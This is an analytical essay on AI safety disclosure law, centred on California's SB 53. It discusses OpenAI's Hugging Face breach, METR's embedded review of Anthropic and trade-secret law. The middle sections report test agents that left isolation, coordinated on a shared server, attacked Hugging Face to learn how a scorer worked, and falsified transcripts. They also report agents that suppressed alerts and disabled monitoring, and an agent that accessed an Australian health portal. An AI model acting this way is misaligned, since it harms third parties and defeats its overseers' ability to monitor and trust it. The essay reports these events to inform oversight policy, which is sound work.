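No public decision followed in the weeks after the accusation. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Gallagher, writing more than a month later, mentions no fine or ruling. (California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over the Hugging Face breach, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the claims as public nuisance and unfair competition.)

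Publication helped outsiders detect a possible violation. The Midas Project made its accusation within days by comparing OpenAI's framework with its system card. OpenAI had published such documents before SB 53 existed, so the act was only partly responsible. SB 53 added a legal consequence, but that part of the system worked less well.

A court hearing such a case would first have to decide what the company had promised, and then whether it had kept its word. Judges must interpret SB 53 liberally, in line with its purposes, but the act has no rule for interpreting a company's framework. OpenAI's sincerity might protect it from a charge of misleading the public, because the act's good-faith exception covers false statements. The exception does not cover failure to follow a framework, so an honest misunderstanding would not by itself excuse OpenAI if a court preferred the Midas Project's reading.

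OpenAI said future versions would state its intended meaning explicitly. If they do, the dispute's main lasting effect may be a clearer but narrower promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the apparent violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

Anthropic, by contrast, published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the act took effect, according to Gallagher. She considers it much thinner than the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. On her account, the more detailed policy remains voluntary. Anthropic had supported SB 53, so hostility to the law is an unlikely explanation for the choice, but any company would have reason to make its legally binding promises the easiest to keep. The law still applies to the voluntary policy in one respect: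 if Anthropic falsely claimed to have carried out a safeguard described there, it could violate the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### The objection that disclosure is not enough

*California's Disclosure Gambit*, a January 2026 essay from Stanford Law School, criticises SB 53 for letting companies describe what they do without proving that it works. The essay notes that the act does not define an adequate risk assessment or forbid developers from releasing a model that fails their own tests. It argues that such a law would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight".

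The essay overlooks developers' duty to comply with their own frameworks. If a developer's framework promises not to release a model that fails its tests, releasing that model breaks the law. This weakens the essay's criticism, but only for companies that have made a clear promise. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much people can disagree about what a promise means. The essay also states that no current model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, which conflicts with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train AI models.

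The author points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure can fail to prevent a disaster, but not whether it reduced the harm, which would require a comparison with similar cases where nobody had to disclose anything. Still, disclosure may do less for frontier AI than for food, because many of the people at risk are not customers and can't protect themselves by buying something else.

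The essay makes a stronger case about enforcement. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under the act, and the attorney general has many other laws to enforce. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. If postponing a release for a week cost such a company just 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose nearly $4 million. The attorney general might count several violations, and a public finding that the company broke the law could hurt it more than the fine, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release.

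Dean Ball, a commentator whose view Gallagher summarises, offers a reasonable defence of SB 53 on standards. He argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to define the best safety practices and that technologists should take the lead. The OpenAI system card supports his argument, listing changes to the company's cybersecurity tests in April, July, August and November 2025 and in February 2026. A test written into the act in September 2025 could have been out of date within months.

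However, a legislature can avoid writing technical rules without leaving them to the companies. Gallagher points to American accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards that companies follow and a federal regulator oversees the board. No comparable body exists for AI, and creating one would take time. Ball's argument is therefore a better defence of SB 53 as a temporary arrangement than as a permanent one.

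Supporters presented the act as a first step, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework. The realistic alternative in 2025 was probably no law at all, since Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 and some industry groups opposed even the weaker bill. SB 53 is clearly better than no law, because it lets the state punish false safety claims and gives some employees a protected way to report danger.

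Whether California goes further than SB 53 depends partly on what the state learns from it. The act requires a yearly review only of the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers, not of whether those companies should have to do more. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of incidents, without naming the companies involved. Because most events count as incidents only after someone has been harmed, the summary could be nearly empty even after a year of serious near misses.

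## The Hugging Face breach: disclosure after a failure

In July 2026, about six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside investigators have since published more about this breach than developers usually publish about their failures, so it is a good case for judging what disclosure achieves after something goes wrong.

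### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a particular flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Each agent (a copy of a model working on its own task with software tools) was supposed to work alone and without open access to the internet, but the agents shared an internal server for installing software packages. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

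| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training, which had been leaving each other messages on the server, used it to reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After the server failed, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI's incident responders; OpenAI also told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw |
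| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests, and within about a day agents were online again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to Hugging Face credentials that its agents had collected | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
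| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were involved | The public |

The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left on the public internet. They used these and flaws in the company's software to run their own commands on 41 of its server processes and download four private code repositories.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it made contact again, this time about the stolen credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's announcement helped the two companies connect their evidence. OpenAI would probably have made the connection anyway, because the alert of 19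 July came from an attack on its own systems and the credentials were among the files its agents had left behind.

OpenAI then told the public within a day, but it was slower to explain what it had known before the attack. It described the May message boards at a security conference on 5 August and published its full report on 26 August. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from that report that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

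In the terms of the earlier calculation, detection (d) worked on 27 June but response (r) failed. Staff traced the alert to the right test and saw the message board, but let the test continue. On 5 July OpenAI found a much more serious compromise, took the server offline, fixed the known flaws and then restarted the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp that the agents were communicating or why that mattered. Some people at OpenAI had the relevant facts, but those who could have kept the tests off did not have or understand them.

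OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Its report includes no outside confirmation of this, and a monitor usually does well on the case that prompted its designers to improve it. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the staff who received it had stopped the test, which they did not do in June.

### What the outside investigators were given

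OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access and its limits in unusual detail. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but relied mainly on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought.

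The investigators initially lacked most of the agents' transcripts. On their first visit, OpenAI supplied about 280, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts it had supplied covered about 30% of the activity.

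OpenAI had initially decided not to assemble a complete set of transcripts, which it said would take substantial extra time. After seeing these results, it searched for every agent that had used the main board during the attack and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators estimated that their final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead them. But reviewers who had not tested that set might have drawn conclusions from less than a third of the evidence, selected by the company under investigation.

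Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. Some of it was wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. When one of the attackers disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, an analysis agent suggested that this was less worrying because other attackers had approved it.

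GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They spot-checked what they could, and wrote that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Using another company's model would have reduced the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential transcripts.

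### What they added to OpenAI's account

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report includes neither agent count. It describes agents communicating and sharing tools, but a reader could easily assume that only a few dozen were involved.

The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes the breach as an attempt to cheat by finding or stealing the answers. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they had found another way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. The scorer did not actually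 make this check. If the investigators are right, protecting the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' main motive for the attack.

The agents' chains of thought also showed that they recognised that the attack was outside their task, and that many joined it partly to help the other agents. The investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found none, though in three to six cases an agent briefly considered it.

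Perhaps the most important finding for future oversight is that agents falsified some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another or had altered the result. All of those the investigators found were small and obvious tests of the technique. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not OpenAI's staff. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI wrote that no manipulation attempt it had observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI was referring to different logs or only to attempts to change past entries. The investigators could not raise the discrepancy because they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. They had learned of the successful falsifications only on their third visit, and if OpenAI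 had not invited them back, the public would probably not know about the falsifications.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance to a narrow scope for the investigation. It covered the agents' actions and reasoning between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the evidence came from 7 July or later. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the agents had penetrated other systems, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. METR had argued in July that a full investigation should look for root causes in training and test whether the developer's remedies addressed them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expected that to take weeks or months.

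The outside investigators therefore examined the agents' conduct but not OpenAI's. The public knows about the decision of 27 June only because OpenAI chose to publish it. OpenAI deserves some credit for that, since the decision was embarrassing and the investigators were not looking for it. But no independent party has checked whether OpenAI's list of missed warnings is complete.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from the basic scope and terms of their work. It let them quote 30 passages from the agents' chains of thought, while their private report had quoted more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders again affected some judgement calls in drafting. A commenter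 on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to these terms and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter suggested that if companies would not grant it, legislators should consider making such investigations compulsory after serious incidents.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July and blocked it completely the next day. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had led the attack and of models derived from it. It later restricted its research systems' access to the internet, required stronger isolation for risky work and extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing. Before the breach, this monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding models.

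OpenAI is also writing rules on who must be told when a model misbehaves and who may pause the work. This looks like the most relevant change, because the people who received the warning on 27 June had no clear reason to treat it as more than an ordinary security problem. In early July, OpenAI restarted its tests within two days, but when another model reached the internet on 20 September despite the new technical controls, it paused the training of its most capable models.

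### The California and Florida cases

Several state governments wanted more information than OpenAI had volunteered. A coalition of attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, demanded transparency about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI for information. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates it to October.

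Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing, and that the testing was a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful to a community or a considerable number of people. He is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation and any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would also force the company to monitor its models and secure its test environments. A court order requiring this would matter more than the penalties, unless the court counted a very large number of violations.

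The complaint contains at least one fact that was in neither August report. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK. The "80 known incidents" Bonta cites are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. His office also says OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered. A government with legal powers can therefore learn more than a company volunteers, though it may still not get everything it asks for.

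OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that its spokesperson pointed to the detailed and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. Similar problems at other laboratories do not show that OpenAI was right to continue the test in June. The company has a better argument about incentives, because Bonta cites its own publications against it, including its October report that agents used within the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. If candour makes a lawsuit easier to win, other developers may publish less. That risk is a stronger reason to make disclosure compulsory than to excuse the conduct companies reveal, since a voluntary system punishes those that reveal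 most.

Florida has sought to go further than SB 53 by giving outsiders a veto over OpenAI's new models. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards and approval from independent third parties, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The request is part of a lawsuit he filed in June, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users.

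The request, as WLRN lists it, does not name a reviewer or a standard for approval. The reviewer would therefore have to decide what counts as safe enough, although specialists have no agreed test. If the reviewer demanded proof, no advanced model could be approved, but a much lower standard might allow approval on evidence as poor as OpenAI's own. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports Uthmeier's argument that Florida's consumer protection law requires him to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training and that rules should apply to the entire industry, "not just one company", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*.

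The courts have not yet tested these arguments in either case. Florida's request was still awaiting the judge's decision, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, and the Associated Press mentions no ruling on it in November. No court had ruled on California's claims by 17 November.

### The Medicare portal case

Disclosure was much slower after another incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government reportedly learned of it only in September. California's complaint mentions access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and Florida's motion cites unauthorised access to an Australian health department system.

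Hugging Face noticed its own breach, announced it and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet once it made the connection. The Australian government apparently did not know that its portal had been accessed, and depended on OpenAI to discover and report it. The delay of about three months may have occurred mostly because OpenAI failed to notice what its agent had done, rather than because it withheld what it knew. Either way, the people responsible for the portal could not check for damage or close the security gap in the meantime. Two incidents can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that prompt disclosure is least certain when the victim has not detected the breach itself and so needs disclosure most.

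### Whether SB 53 covers either incident

Neither incident fits easily into SB 53's categories of critical safety incident. OpenAI lost control of its agents at Hugging Face, but neither August report mentions the death or injury that would make the loss of control reportable, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The only remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception must also show increased catastrophic risk.

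The breach arguably qualifies. The agents falsified records to deceive OpenAI's scorer and used a forged access token to take control of an OpenAI server. The exception for tests designed to provoke such deception probably does not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking ability. OpenAI described the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, which is some evidence of increased risk.

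OpenAI could reply that a test scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, and that the agents made little effort to deceive its staff. Wijk and colleagues' findings partly support the second claim, since the clearest attempts they found to deceive people were aimed at Hugging Face and other targets. Because such reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

The Medicare case almost certainly falls outside the definition. Reading private data without permission is not a catastrophic harm under the act, and neither state is reported to have alleged that the agent deceived OpenAI. Even when an incident qualifies, SB 53 requires the developer to report it to a Californian agency but not to the victim. The deadline starts only when the developer discovers it, so it gives no protection if the developer fails to notice the incident.

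### What an earlier reviewer would have needed to see

Disclosure did some good after the breach. Hugging Face and OpenAI were able to match their evidence, JFrog could fix flaws that might have affected its other customers, and outside researchers corrected or extended OpenAI's account on several points. The states also gained evidence for their cases. But disclosure could not undo the data theft, and the most useful information for preventing the attack had been inside OpenAI since at least 27 June.

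The documents developers usually publish would not have revealed the breach. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, so it had no occasion to publish a system card or transparency report for it. A confidential quarterly summary of the risks of internal use would probably have been too general and too late. An outside reviewer would have needed the security alerts as they arrived, the agents' messages and chains of thought, knowledge of tests of unreleased models, and the authority to keep ExploitGym switched off after 5 July.

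That is a lot of access to ask for, but the reviewer would not have needed to understand everything that Wijk and colleagues later worked out over six days on site with the help of many AI readers. To decide to stop the test, the reviewer would have needed to know only that agents that should have been isolated were communicating and had taken control of a server. OpenAI had both facts by 5 July, so the reviewer would have had six days to act before the break-in began. Even if OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as a reportable incident, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have allowed it to wait until 12 July, the second day of the attack.

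## METR inside Anthropic: external review and trade secrets

Outside investigators came to OpenAI only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic has let METR, the evaluation group that took part in that investigation, examine its evidence on risk since 2025, though no accident prompted the review. METR began by reading drafts of the company's reports and now has staff working in its offices. The facts most relevant to risk are often the ones a developer least wants its rivals to learn, a problem that METR has run into and that any reviewer of a frontier developer will face.

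### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of these reviews. It covered the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what it planned to withhold from the public. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review.

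In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. METR (2026) thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

METR's next review was harsher. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a section on automated research, which concerns the risk that AI could speed up AI development so much that dangerous abilities appear suddenly. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used its models. METR considered the results weak evidence because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had shown that people estimate such things badly. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

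That report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the employee survey, which Anthropic summarised but did not publish. A report without redactions can therefore withhold as much as a heavily redacted one. METR had seen some of the unpublished evidence through other projects and did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

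In all three reviews, METR responded to an argument that Anthropic had chosen to make. METR set its own questions for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

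### The terms announced in October 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes this as the first step of his plan.

Anthropic and the reviewers then had to agree on who would control publication. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On 14 October METR published its approach to working with developers. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that readers be told about any limits on access and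 any redactions. METR also wants the right to say whether its findings depend on information a developer has redacted.

Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. It withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network). Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It also reports that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the need is great enough.

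Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights, because Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
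| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may dispute this publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterward. Until then, Anthropic can stop SecureBio from publishing its findings. Independent evaluators at the same company can therefore differ in how much they can see and publish, and readers need to know which terms apply before deciding how much to infer from an evaluator's silence.

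Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." His point about volume is fair, since the three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach had to delegate most of their reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. METR's team has the advantage of staying at Anthropic, so it can return to a question after the first answer turns out to be incomplete.

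Anthropic also picks its own evaluators, and no law obliges it to keep them, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. METR takes no payment for its reviews, but its *Featured Research* page discloses that Anthropic and other companies give it free access to their models for its evaluations and research. METR could do little of this work if developers stopped inviting it, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them, although its May 2026 review shows that it will criticise a company that gives it access.

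### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR had worked on it since 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team. Press accounts seem to disagree about when METR's access began because they are describing two projects. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the assessment began well before the embedded evaluators' work and is separate from it. METR's access for the assessment therefore dates from 12 August, while the embedded team had started to receive employee-like access by 15 October.

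The two projects also had different redaction terms. For the assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. The report therefore does not test the narrower redaction rights that Anthropic announced in October.

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and staffing; test results for unreleased models; forecasts for future ones; and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

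Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, such as those whose answers a program can check, and METR was less sure about broader work. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main numerical evidence is Anthropic's index, which combines scores from many tests into one measure of capability and is modelled on a similar index by Epoch AI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval does not cover all the uncertainty, as Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. One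 possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR lists this among the ways it may have overestimated the acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the rate has doubled and that share is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than working alone, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

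In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had made much the same criticism of Anthropic's survey in May. It found no sign of a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed data.

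On the same day, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after reading both the public version of the August report and a private one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider with only the public version could not have reliably detected the understatement.

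### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had trouble describing some of the redactions without revealing what they covered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that this table and other notes in the report account for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

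Readers can therefore tell that evidence is missing and roughly where, which is better than an unmarked omission, but they still can't check the reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement far more than they ideally would on such an important question.

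Readers must take some findings on trust much more than others. The published estimates include data from unreleased models, which the blogger thezvi argues rule out the idea that the pace was steady apart from one jump with a model called Mythos. He notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could still defend that idea. Readers can follow this argument, though they depend on Anthropic for accurate scores. But thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't judge the finding that matters most for predicting what happens next, and METR has little confidence in it.

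Anthropic had already published an acceleration figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR therefore added fairly little to what the company had said about the size of the effect. It added more by confirming the acceleration independently, estimating how much of it came from AI, and disagreeing with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold.

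The episode is a weaker test of Anthropic's openness than a finding with no appeal to shareholders would have been. Anthropic may have welcomed the headline because it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, and METR apparently did not set out to confirm it, since thezvi says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

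### The case for keeping the secrets

Developers have good reasons to protect details of computing power, training methods and architecture, which can be expensive to discover but cheap to copy. A rival that learns how much computing power a company devotes to each stage of training can skip the experiments that failed. The harm is also permanent, because a competitor cannot unlearn a method. A company that cannot protect its discoveries has less reason to pay for them.

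The same details are also relevant to assessing risk. To judge whether dangerous abilities will arrive next year, a reviewer needs to know how fast computing power is growing and which methods are making it more productive. Architecture matters too, as the fears about the looped design of OpenAI's Astra showed. Publishing a full description of such a design to warn the public might also help it spread. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap between valuable secrets and relevant evidence leads to disputes and redactions.

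McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but gave a reason for them that does not depend on profit: publishing exactly what is driving the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, full disclosure would worsen the danger that METR was measuring, and the companies that gained most from the published methods might take fewer precautions than Anthropic.

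It would be a mistake to dismiss this as an excuse.

The trade-secret argument is strong for methods that speed up research, since a description detailed enough to serve as evidence would also let rivals copy them. It is much weaker for accounts of incidents, monitoring or crossed thresholds, which seldom reveal how to train a better model. Reviewers can also publish ratios instead of amounts, as METR did when it reported growth of 1.9 times. But the developer decides which information would help its rivals, and outsiders can't check that judgment without reading the redacted passage. Anthropic's October terms partly address this by letting METR, which has read the passage, say publicly that a redaction goes too far.

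### What American law protects

Anthropic agreed to METR's review, so the review does not raise the constitutional question that a law forcing developers to publish trade secrets would. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

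Monsanto made pesticides and could not sell them without registering them with the Environmental Protection Agency, which required data on health, safety and the environment. Federal law let the agency use one company's data in judging a rival's application and disclose some of it to the public. The court's answer depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto handed over each set of data:

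| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Could disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, and the government might owe compensation |
| From October 1978 | Only limited protection, which the law spelled out | No |

For the last period, the court reasoned that Monsanto knew the conditions and chose to submit its data in return for the right to sell. As long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest, the exchange could "hardly be called a taking". Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not block the law.

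The court also said that if disclosure reveals that a product is harmful and sales fall, the company's loss is not a taking of a trade secret, because it comes from customers valuing the product less and not from a rival learning the secret. By that reasoning, a developer would have a weak claim against a law that made it reveal a failed safety test, and a stronger one against a law that made it reveal its training method.

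However, *Monsanto* helps AI regulators less than it first appears to. Pesticide makers received a government licence in return for their data, whereas American developers generally need no licence to release a model. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette makers' ingredient lists public, despite the state's interest in public health. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court described *Monsanto* as a case about permission to sell dangerous products and declined to apply it to raisins. A state that wanted to rely on *Monsanto* would probably have to argue that frontier models, like pesticides, are dangerous products.

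xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought these questions to court in December 2025, when it challenged California's AB 2013. That law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources or owners, roughly how much there is and whether it contains copyrighted material. Unlike SB 53, with its redaction clause, AB 2013 has no express exception for trade secrets. xAI argued that the law takes its property and compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.

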